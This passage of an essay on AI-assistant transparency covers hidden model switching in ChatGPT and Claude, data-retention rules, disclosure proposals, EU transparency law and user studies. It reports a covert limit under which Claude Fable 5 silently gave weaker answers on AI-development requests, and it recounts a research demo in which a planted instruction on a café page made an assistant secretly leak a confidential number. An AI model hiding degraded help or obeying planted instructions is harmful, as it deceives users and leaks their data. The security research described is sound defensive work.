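None of this explains why OpenAI had to make the switch without telling users. One possible reason is that a distressed person could feel accused or dismissed if told that software had flagged their message. OpenAI did not give that reason, and its later note described the switch fairly gently, as sending sensitive conversations to models that handle them "with extra care".

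### When the name stays the same

A label naming the model would have helped in August and September 2025, but not in several other cases, because the system changed while its name stayed the same.

In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o so flattering that it endorsed users' destructive emotions, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The menu read "GPT-4o" before and after the update. GPT-5 later improved without a change of name. On OpenAI's automated test of difficult mental-health conversations, the August version behaved as the company wanted 27% of the time and the October version 92%, but a note reading "Used GPT-5" would have looked the same under a reply from either.

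The plainest example involves a ChatGPT setting that lets paying users choose how long a reasoning model works before it answers. The "Extended" option is for harder questions. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), on 10 January 2026 the company shortened the thinking time for two other options in GPT-5.2 because people seemed to prefer faster answers. It accidentally shortened Extended too, and restored the old level on 4 February. For 25 days, users who chose Extended got less thinking time than before, while the screen still showed the model and setting they had chosen.

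To its credit, OpenAI disclosed that mistake itself. It didn't say in the release notes how much worse the answers were, and the difference may have been small. But the case is more worrying than the GPT-5 launch in one respect, because even a regular user could easily miss a few extra errors.

Other substitutions follow published rules that users are unlikely to have read. Since March 2026, a paying user who reaches the limit for a stronger model may get GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model that does not appear in the menu. OpenAI's reason is that users can keep working, which many would probably prefer to waiting.

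OpenAI gave 15 days' notice before it finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Altman had promised "plenty of notice" in August 2025. In May 2026 the company gave 90 days' notice that it would retire o3.

### Claude Fable 5: one visible switch and one hidden limit

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, but its hacking and biology abilities were strong enough that the company did not want everyone to have them. Separate AI systems called classifiers therefore check each request, and if they detect certain subjects, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says, "Users will be informed whenever this occurs".

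Anthropic expected switches from Fable to Opus to affect fewer than 5% of sessions. If they were spread evenly, someone who opened five sessions a week would see one about once a month at most. They were uneven because Anthropic had set the biology safeguard to catch most requests in that field, so a biologist might rarely get Fable, while a novelist might never be switched to Opus.

According to Anthropic's help text, which Constellation Research quoted around the time of the launch, the user sees a notice explaining the switch and a label on the reply naming the model that wrote it. The model menu then changes to Opus and stays there for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back. OpenAI had left the menu on the user's chosen model and returned to that model afterwards. Anthropic's approach keeps the menu accurate, but someone who misses the notice could spend the next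 hour with the weaker model.

Fable 5 also deliberately gave weaker help, without telling the user, when it detected requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the systems used to train large models. Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of its 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that researchers spotted the paragraph within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the limit "secret sabotage".

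The four arrangements differed in what the user could see:

| Case | What produced the reply | Model menu | Mark on the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT safety routing, September 2025 | Another model | User's choice | None |
| ChatGPT safety routing, October 2025 | Another model | User's choice | "Used GPT-5", easy to miss |
| Fable 5 on hacking or biology | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Notice and model's name |
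| Fable 5 on AI development, at launch | Fable 5, deliberately weakened | Fable 5 | None |

The hidden limit is the worst of these for calibrated trust. An engineer who asked for help with training code would have got a poor answer from the model Anthropic described as the best on general release. They might reasonably have concluded that the approach was bad, since even Fable couldn't make it work. Checking the model's name would have reinforced this mistake, because the name was correct.

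Anthropic first told critics that the limit avoided helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms". In a later statement, reproduced by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, it said it had made the limit invisible because people can probe a visible safeguard to find its edges, so a visible one has to be robust and takes time to build. An invisible one, it said, can be narrower and will catch fewer innocent requests.

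This is a serious objection to showing seams, because designers of seamful systems mostly imagine a user who wants to do a job well. A notice that helps such a user also helps someone testing which wording gets past the filter. Anthropic warned that making the safeguard visible might also bring more false alarms for a while, which would inconvenience honest users.

The company apologised the day after the launch, calling its choice "the wrong tradeoff", and said that flagged requests about AI development would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, as other flagged requests did. According to Anthropic's current help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, users can also turn off automatic switching. If they do, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and they can reword the request or send it to a weaker model themselves. ChatGPT users had asked for that kind of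 control in September 2025.

The help page also warns that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including memory, files and web pages. The browser assistant in the chest-pain example could therefore switch models because of a page the user had open. For companies that build on Claude through the programming interface, a blocked request stops unless the developer has set up a fallback, so the heart helper's users would learn of a switch only if its owner chose to show it.

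The launch is only weak evidence that openness works. Anthropic announced two restrictions in the same product on the same day, a visible one on up to 5% of sessions and a hidden one on 0.03% of traffic, and the hidden one caused the uproar. But the people it affected were AI researchers, who read system cards and have large audiences, and some of them also objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic would go on using its best model for its own AI research while weakening it for others. A visible limit on the same subject might have made these researchers nearly as angry.

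### A storage rule attached to the model

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it also changed how long it kept business customers' data. It announced that it would store all traffic to Fable 5, and to later models of similar ability, for 30 days, including traffic that arrived through other companies' services. Anthropic wanted the data to detect attacks spread over many requests and to reduce false alarms. It promised not to train on the data, to log every time an employee viewed it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

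Data rules usually depend on the product tier, as the audits found, but here they depended on the model. Two employees could type the same question into the same window on the same business account, and whether the 30-day rule applied would depend on which model each had selected. A business that had assessed Anthropic's terms in May would have needed to check them again in June, before its staff tried the new model.

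Anthropic disclosed the rule, which came with more protections than most personal accounts have. But it appeared near the end of a long post about a new model's abilities, and people choosing the most capable model from a menu are thinking about the answer they want, not the rule.

The rule also affects people who have never heard of Fable. If the heart helper's owner moved the app to Fable 5 through a cloud company, Anthropic would keep users' questions for 30 days, whatever the owner's policy said about deletion. The owner would have to update that policy, but the chat window would look the same to users if the owner forgot.

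### What complaints can and cannot establish

These incidents show, as interviews and surveys had not, that people relied on a system that differed from the one they thought they were using. This had practical consequences for some of them, including writers, businesses and people in mental distress. Most of the important facts don't depend on users' impressions, because OpenAI confirmed the broken router, the rerouted messages and the shortened thinking time, and Anthropic confirmed the hidden limit.

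Complaints are a poor measure of how often such mismatches happen. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users in August 2025, while the study of the campaign for GPT-4o drew on 1,482 posts by people attached enough to a model to join a public campaign. Users who never noticed the change did not post about it, and their trust is the most likely to have been misplaced.

Small samples add to the problem. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) measures how Reddit discussion of assistants shifts around new releases. Its narrowest comparison had only 24 posts from before the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, so one extra post could move a result by about four percentage points. The figures for GPT-5 are steadier. Shifts in roughly the first nine days resembled those over the full period (a correlation of 0.78), which is slight evidence that the router's problems on the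 first day were not the main grievance.

The incidents that became public had left some visible evidence. Users could tell from the tone of the replies that GPT-4o was gone, and Anthropic had described the hidden limit in its own system card. If a router sent a tenth of difficult questions to a weaker model that wrote in the same style, the public might never find out. Providers could count such cases by asking a sample of users which model they thought had answered, then checking their responses against records of which model did.

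Each of these incidents happened within one company's product, so resemblance between rival assistants was not to blame. Nobody mistook Claude for ChatGPT or carried a good opinion of one over to the other. People were misled because the interface stayed the same while the system behind it changed, as with Anthropic's 2025 change to its training default. This does fit the part of the claim about users not noticing when the system changes, although users who saw "GPT-4o" in the menu were misled by an incorrect label.

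## Proposals for telling users, and tests of whether they work

Proposals for informing users differ in what they cover, when users get the information, and whom users have to trust for its accuracy. For example, an accurate note under each reply in September 2025 would have shown ChatGPT users that GPT-5 was answering, even if they had picked another model, but not who could read the conversation.

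| Proposal | What the user learns | When | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note on the reply | Model, web search, sources | With each reply | Provider, though users can check the sources |
| Sharing notice | That staff may read the chat, or that another service is getting data | Before typing, or as it happens | Provider |
| Special mode | That stricter data rules apply | On entering the mode | Provider, perhaps with an outside auditor |
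| Account badge | That business terms apply | All the time | Provider |
| Published system prompt | The assistant's standing instructions | Whenever someone looks them up | Provider |
| Disclosure log | What left the system, for whom and why | Afterwards | Hardware makers and whoever checks the code |
| Legal notice | That the user is dealing with an AI | By the first exchange | Provider, with regulators enforcing |

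Most of these proposals require users to trust what the provider tells them. Users have some reason to, because a company that lies in writing about data risks lawsuits and fines. But a notice can be wrong without anyone lying, as ChatGPT's menu was when OpenAI accidentally shortened the "Extended" thinking time.

### Notes on the reply

The simplest proposal is a line under each reply showing the model's name, whether the assistant searched the web, and which pages it used. Parts of this already exist, such as the note "Used GPT-5" and the lists of links that many assistants add after a search. The software around the model has to produce the line, because it can record what ran, while a model's statements about itself are unreliable.

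Model names are the least useful thing to tell users. Someone worried about chest pain learns little from "gpt-oss-20b", and "Claude Opus 5" helps only people who follow model releases. Everyone would know what they could do next if they saw a line such as "a stronger model is available for this question". But the company showing that line may also sell the stronger model, and so have a reason to show it too often.

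A "No web search" notice is plainer, and would have corrected the belief of some free ChatGPT users interviewed in 2023 that the assistant was looking things up. Citing sources goes further because readers can then check a claim without trusting the provider.

### Notices at the moment of sharing

After comparing the rules of five assistants, Christakis, in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, sets out ten recommendations. Three of them are notices tied to a particular moment:

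- a standard notice in the interface that people may review chats, which the full study would extend to how long the company keeps the reviewed ones
- where feasible, a message to the user when a conversation goes to a human reviewer, or a log of such access that the user can read
- a notice whenever the chatbot shares data with another service, with a control to turn the sharing off

The third would matter most for assistants that are part of a larger group of products. Gemini may send a user's precise location to Google Maps, and it can work with Gmail, Photos, Calendar and outside services such as Spotify. Some of these connections work automatically. Google's help page, as Christakis quotes it, warns that the data may touch on "race, religion, and health".

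Unlike a cloud host, a connected service may itself be a controller and use the data under its own policy. For the heart helper, the notice might read, "We are sending your name, postcode and the words 'chest tightness' to the appointment service."

Christakis wants this notice to appear when the sharing occurs. The data may already have been sent by then, so the control would stop only later transfers. Asking users before sharing would protect them better but would add a click to every booking, and people who click through cookie banners would probably click through this request too.

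Other recommendations on the list would make notices unnecessary. Christakis would have companies end the rule that a thumbs-up cancels a user's opt-out from training, instead of warning users about it. He would also let people keep their chat history without allowing training, an option Gemini's settings did not offer.

### A separate mode for sensitive subjects

Several assistants already have a temporary, private or "incognito" chat mode. According to Christakis, these modes generally keep a conversation out of the user's history, limit the assistant's memory and exclude the chat from training. The company still stores the chat for a short time and can open it for security reasons or to investigate abuse. A temporary chat therefore affects what users see later more than who can read their words now. It is also a poor fit for health questions, because someone whose symptoms last for weeks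 may want to go back to the conversation.

Christakis proposes a "Sealed Mode" for health, mental health and similar subjects. It would have a clear label, and six protections would apply by default:

1. The company does not train on the conversations or use them to improve its models, apart from narrow safety exceptions that it defines beforehand.
2. The assistant can remember details within the mode but never uses them elsewhere, and the user can see and delete them.
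3. The mode carries no advertising, and its contents play no part in choosing ads anywhere else.
4. The company keeps conversations for a strictly limited time and deletes them quickly by default.
5. Staff do not routinely read them. Any exception has to meet set criteria and leave a record that auditors can check.
6. Few employees have access, they have it only while they need it, and unalterable logs and regular independent reviews keep track of them.

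The full study adds encryption and similar technical barriers, so that some of these protections would hold even if the company wanted to break them. As evidence that this is feasible, Christakis cites Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests on servers designed so that they cannot keep the data, and a similar system that Meta built for WhatsApp. Both are good precedents for processing a message privately, but weaker ones for the second protection, because they avoid keeping data, while a health assistant that remembers last month's symptoms has to store them.

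There is probably demand for such a mode. Christakis cites a 2024 Consumer Reports survey of more than 2,000 US adults in which 45% said chatbot companies should never store health information.

Users would still have to choose Sealed Mode. People who drift from work into personal matters, as most did in the six-month study of emotional support, would start in the ordinary mode and probably stay there. An assistant could suggest switching when the subject changes, but by then it would have received the first sensitive message under the ordinary rules.

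The name "Sealed Mode" could also lead users to expect too much, because the six protections limit the company, but a court could still order it to hand over whatever it had stored. Christakis leaves open who would check the protections, with options ranging from a company's own declaration to a seal from a data protection authority. He insists on some form of independent verification, since Sealed Mode would otherwise be a marketing label. He also says his recommendations need testing.

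### Badges and published instructions

Microsoft Copilot shows a green shield in its window when someone signs in with a work account covered by Microsoft's business data terms, under which Microsoft does not use the chats to train its general-purpose models. The shield lets users tell a protected business account from a personal one, which the audits found hard to do from the chat window.

The shield icon could also mislead. Microsoft's business terms protect the employer's data, but they also let the employer's administrators keep and search employees' chats. An employee who takes the shield to mean "nobody can read this" would be wrong, and their employer may be the reader they care about most. A sentence would do better than an icon, such as "Your employer can read this chat. Microsoft will not train on it."

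Some companies publish their system prompts. Anthropic has done so for its Claude apps since August 2024. xAI began in May 2025, after an unauthorised change had made its assistant Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. When Grok posted antisemitic messages that July, reporters checked the published prompt and found a recent line encouraging politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated.

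Hardly anyone with a tight chest will read a system prompt, so publishing prompts helps users mainly through the journalists and researchers who do read them. Publication also covers only the instructions that the company chooses to release. Anthropic's published prompts would not include the heart helper owner's instructions to Claude about steering people towards a booking. Readers also cannot confirm that the published text is the one in use.

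### A log that the provider cannot quietly edit

Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, try to give users proof of how their data is handled, so that they don't have to take the provider's word for it. Under their principle of "confine or declare", a user's data stays confidential unless the system first records exactly what it is about to disclose, to whom and why, in a log that the user can read.

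The design relies on *confidential computing*, in which a processor runs a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner can't look into. The processor can also sign a fingerprint of the program, so that someone far away can check which software is running. A conversation then goes through six steps:

1. Before sending anything, the user's device checks the fingerprint of the AI service and the identity of the log it will write to.
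2. The message travels encrypted into the protected area, where the model reads it. The software ties the message, and anything it produces from it, such as a search query, to that user.
3. If the assistant needs to send something out, it first submits the exact contents, the recipient and the reason to the log, which runs in a protected area of its own.
4. The service waits for confirmation that the log has stored the record. If none comes, it sends nothing.
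5. It then sends those contents, and only those, to that recipient.
6. The user can fetch the records at any time. Each has a signature and a number in sequence, so the user's software will report an error if one is missing or altered.

Checking the log's identity in the first step stops a provider from keeping two logs and showing users the clean one. The same rule applies to disclosures to the provider itself, such as when its staff want to investigate a fault.

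The researchers demonstrated the system with invented data. A user gave an assistant a confidential reference number, told it not to send the number to outside services, and later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a planted instruction to open another web address with the number in it and not to mention doing so. The assistant obeyed and replied only that the café was open from 7 am to 7 pm. The log showed the outgoing request, including the number. The user reported the incident, and a second AI program examined the conversation inside the protected area and sent the provider a short report that identified the planted instruction but left out the number.

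Recording everything added little time. On 723 test tasks that involved many calls to outside services, the average task took 154.34 seconds with the log and 153.66 seconds without it, a difference of 0.44%. All 13,402 outgoing requests matched a record. The model completed only 13% of the tasks, but it did equally well with and without the log.

In the café example, the log showed the leak only after the number had been sent, and only to a user who knew where to look. The log recorded the reason for sending it as "execute the model-selected external tool", which would fit a harmless request just as well. Users still have to trust the hardware makers, whoever checked the code, and the outside companies that receive the data. The provider could also write its records in a code that users can't read. Shiina and colleagues assume that it would not, because the suspicious records would remain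 for others to examine.

They did not test the log on users. It records disclosures, so it deals only with confidentiality and would not show whether the assistant was wrong about the chest pain.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act has required companies to tell users certain things since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), passed in July, amended the Act to simplify how it works in practice. According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a law firm's briefing, the amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems but left the substance of these transparency duties unchanged.

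Article 50 contains four of these duties, which the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* summarises:

- Companies that provide an AI system which interacts directly with people must make sure they know it is an AI, unless this is obvious.
- Providers must put marks that software can detect in the text, images, audio and video their systems generate. Systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to comply.
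- Organisations that use AI to recognise emotions or sort people by biometric traits must tell the people concerned.
- Organisations must label deepfakes, and also AI-written text that they publish on matters of public interest without human review.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, and national authorities do most of the enforcing.

Only the first duty does much for chat users, and it requires little more than telling them "this is an AI". Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a company's notice must make clear that the user is dealing with something artificial, and "this system uses LLMs" is not enough by itself. Article 50 does not require the provider to name the model, the system prompt's author or the people who may read the chat.

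The guidelines go a little further for AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. An agent that contacts other people should say whom it is acting for. It should also identify itself to its own user at key steps, including when it relies on another AI system's output. The guidelines are not binding. The European Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated in November, describes them as adopted.

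All four assistants in the chest-pain example could comply by using the same sentence. That would help someone who had mistaken one of them for a nurse, but it wouldn't help anyone tell a good assistant from a bad one. The Commission also recommends standard labels and symbols, which make AI easier to recognise but would also make assistants look slightly more alike.

According to the guidelines, one prominent notice will usually be enough, but riskier uses such as health advice probably need repeated reminders. The heart helper might therefore have to remind its users several times that it is an AI. Article 50 would not require it to disclose its instruction to push bookings, though consumer law might.

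The Commission considers a notice that appears only in a company's terms and conditions insufficient to meet the duty. Yet companies put most of their rules on data in similar documents. Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, obliges them to tell people who controls their data, why it is used, who receives it and how long it is kept, but they usually do this in a privacy policy.

### Tests of notices about reliability

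Of these proposals, showing users sources has the best evidence. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, sources increased reliance on correct answers and reduced it on incorrect ones. In ordinary use, though, people seldom open them.

A more ambitious idea is to show users how much a model's answers vary. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers, and a single reply doesn't show this. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) tested this idea in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*. They recruited 19 people at their university, nearly all graduate students, and gave each person one of four questions. The questions covered the invention of the light bulb, the densities of Jupiter and Saturn, work-life balance, and a logic puzzle about three girls and their siblings.

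Each participant saw a single answer from GPT-4, ten answers side by side, and another ten with similar passages highlighted in matching colours. After each version, they filled in questionnaires on effort, trust and how human the system seemed. Scores on these questionnaires showed no statistically significant difference between versions. But a study of this kind with 19 people can reliably detect only a fairly large effect, of roughly two-thirds of a standard deviation, so it could easily have missed a smaller but useful one.

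The interviews afterwards suggest that an average might not change because people interpret disagreement between answers differently. One person who got the logic puzzle decided from the conflicting answers that the model "has no idea what it's talking about", while another participant took disagreement as a sign that the model knew a lot. People who saw ten answers that agreed trusted the model more, and one said they "wouldn't even check Google".

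Agreement between answers is a poor guide to correctness when a model makes the same mistake repeatedly. Swoopes and colleagues ask what would happen if the wrong answer came up more often than the right one, and this happens in their own example. Keira is the oldest child in her family, while Clarissa is the youngest in hers and has a brother, so Clarissa is the one with an elder brother. Of the ten answers that the paper reproduces, eight began by naming Keira. A user who went with the majority would have been wrong, and more confident than after reading one answer.

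Other researchers have tried to teach people how the model works. In the PatchLens study from November 2026, Lincroft and colleagues gave 32 non-experts their browser tool for looking inside a language model, and gave another 29 a tool called Transformer Explainer, which illustrates a model's structure. Both groups then answered 13 multiple-choice questions. The PatchLens group averaged 7.44 correct answers and the other group 8.66. The plausible range for the difference ran from 2.78 points in favour of Transformer Explainer to 0.34 in favour of PatchLens, so the study does not show that either tool taught more.

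The study had no group that used only an ordinary chat window and no test beforehand, so it can't show how much either tool taught. More worryingly, PatchLens users rated their own understanding slightly higher than the other group did, despite scoring lower. Their ratings exceeded their scores on six of the nine topics, compared with one topic in the other group. Two of their three weakest topics were telling a confident model from a correct one and telling text a model produced from text it had looked up, which are the two that someone judging an answer needs most. The researchers didn't test these differences topic by topic, so the pattern is tentative and needs follow-up.

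Lincroft and colleagues also cite tests of short lessons on AI, with conflicting results. In one, by Puppart and Aru, an explanation of how ChatGPT works and where it fails did not make people less likely to accept its wrong recommendations, and it made them ignore more of the right ones. In another, participants judged replies more accurately after a two-hour workshop, which is far longer than any lesson a chat window could include.

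Companies already name the model under a reply, but no known experiment has tested whether this helps people rely on it appropriately.

### What the padlock and private browsing suggest

No published test seems to show that any of the confidentiality proposals helps people judge who can read their chats. Two precedents from web browsers are discouraging.

For decades, browsers showed a padlock beside the address of a website with an encrypted connection. The padlock meant that nobody between the user and the site could read the traffic. It did not show who ran the site, and a criminal's copy of a bank's website could have one too. Von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, researchers at Google, surveyed 1,880 people for a 2022 paper and found that 89% misunderstood the icon. Many took it as a sign that the site itself was trustworthy. In 2023 Google replaced the padlock in its Chrome browser with a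 neutral symbol, noting that nearly all phishing sites by then had encrypted connections.

Also, only 23% to 44% of people in the survey mentioned the padlock when asked to judge a website. Most people may therefore overlook an icon such as Microsoft's green shield, and most of those who notice it may read too much into it.

Private browsing is an even closer parallel to temporary chats. It stops the browser from keeping a history on the user's own computer, but websites, employers and internet providers can still see what the person does. Browsers explain this on the page that appears when the mode opens. To test these explanations, Wu, Gupta and colleagues had 460 people each read one of 13 texts and then answer questions about 20 situations (*Your Secrets Are Safe*, 2018). The texts were the desktop and mobile explanations from six browsers, plus a vague one for comparison.

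- 56% thought that Google would not save their searches even if they were logged in to a Google account.
- 40% thought that websites could not estimate their location.
- 37% thought that an employer could not track them.
- 27% thought that the mode gave them extra protection against viruses.

The explanations failed to correct most of the misconceptions the researchers tested, and some made certain misconceptions more common. All the participants had just read a text about private browsing, which is more than most people do before opening a private window. In 2024, Google settled a US lawsuit over data it had collected from people using private browsing, and agreed to delete billions of records and rewrite its notice.

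A temporary chat gives the same signals, with a different look, a reassuring name and no history afterwards. Researchers could test it with the same method, by showing people each assistant's notice and asking whether the company keeps the chat, whether its staff or an employer can read it, and whether a court could obtain it. This would be inexpensive and would show which wording misleads people least before millions rely on it.

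These precedents favour Sealed Mode over a simple notice in that it protects people who have read nothing about it. Someone who typed a symptom into Sealed Mode and assumed that the company would not train on it, use it to target advertising or let staff browse it would be right. A notice works only if people read it and understand it correctly. The confine-or-declare system also protects people who never open the log, as long as its software works as described. For both, there is evidence that engineers can build such systems, but nobody has measured whether people would understand them.

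### What telling people costs

The Commission warns in its guidelines about "banner blindness", people's habit of ignoring messages that appear too often. The disclosure log has this problem on a larger scale, because the test tasks produced about 18.5 records each. Someone who gave an assistant five such tasks a day would collect about 93 records and need nearly eight minutes to check them at five seconds each.

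But a log can work without everyone reading it. Suppose one user in 1,000 checks and would recognise a leak, and a provider improperly discloses data on 10,000 users. The chance that nobody notices is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. If the provider discloses data on only ten people, that chance is 99%. Logs therefore protect users much better against large disclosures than against small ones, such as an employee looking up a former partner's chats. Software that read the log for users and flagged anything unusual would help more, provided it didn't come from the company that wrote the log.

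Warnings can also shift the burden of protecting sensitive information from the company to the user. Christakis, citing a European Data Protection Board report on ChatGPT, argues that it is not enough to tell people to withhold such information while the product invites them to share it. Users who withhold it may get worse answers, since a reply about chest pain is better if the assistant has the person's age and medical history. He thinks a notice about human review makes the company more open but does not make the user responsible for what happens next. The practical safeguard is to protect users by default, so that they don't have to act.

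Disclosure is hardest to reconcile with security. Companies scan chats for signs of fraud, weapons and abuse, and a message saying "a reviewer is reading this conversation" would warn the people they are looking for. Anthropic gave a similar reason for initially hiding its limits on AI research in Fable 5. The confine-or-declare design worsens the conflict because it treats the provider like any other recipient, so if the safety system sent staff a warning about a user, that user could look it up.

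In OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, which the company described in September 2026, software reviews conversations and sends the company only a limited set of predefined signals. Shiina and colleagues reply that even limited signals carry information about the user, so people should be able to inspect each one. Keeping the signals secret hides mistakes as well as investigations, but showing users a full record helps fraudsters learn which messages raise an alarm. A company could delay releasing the record until a review has closed, or have an independent auditor read it in the meantime. Either way, most users could eventually find out who had read their conversations, though the small number under investigation would wait longer.
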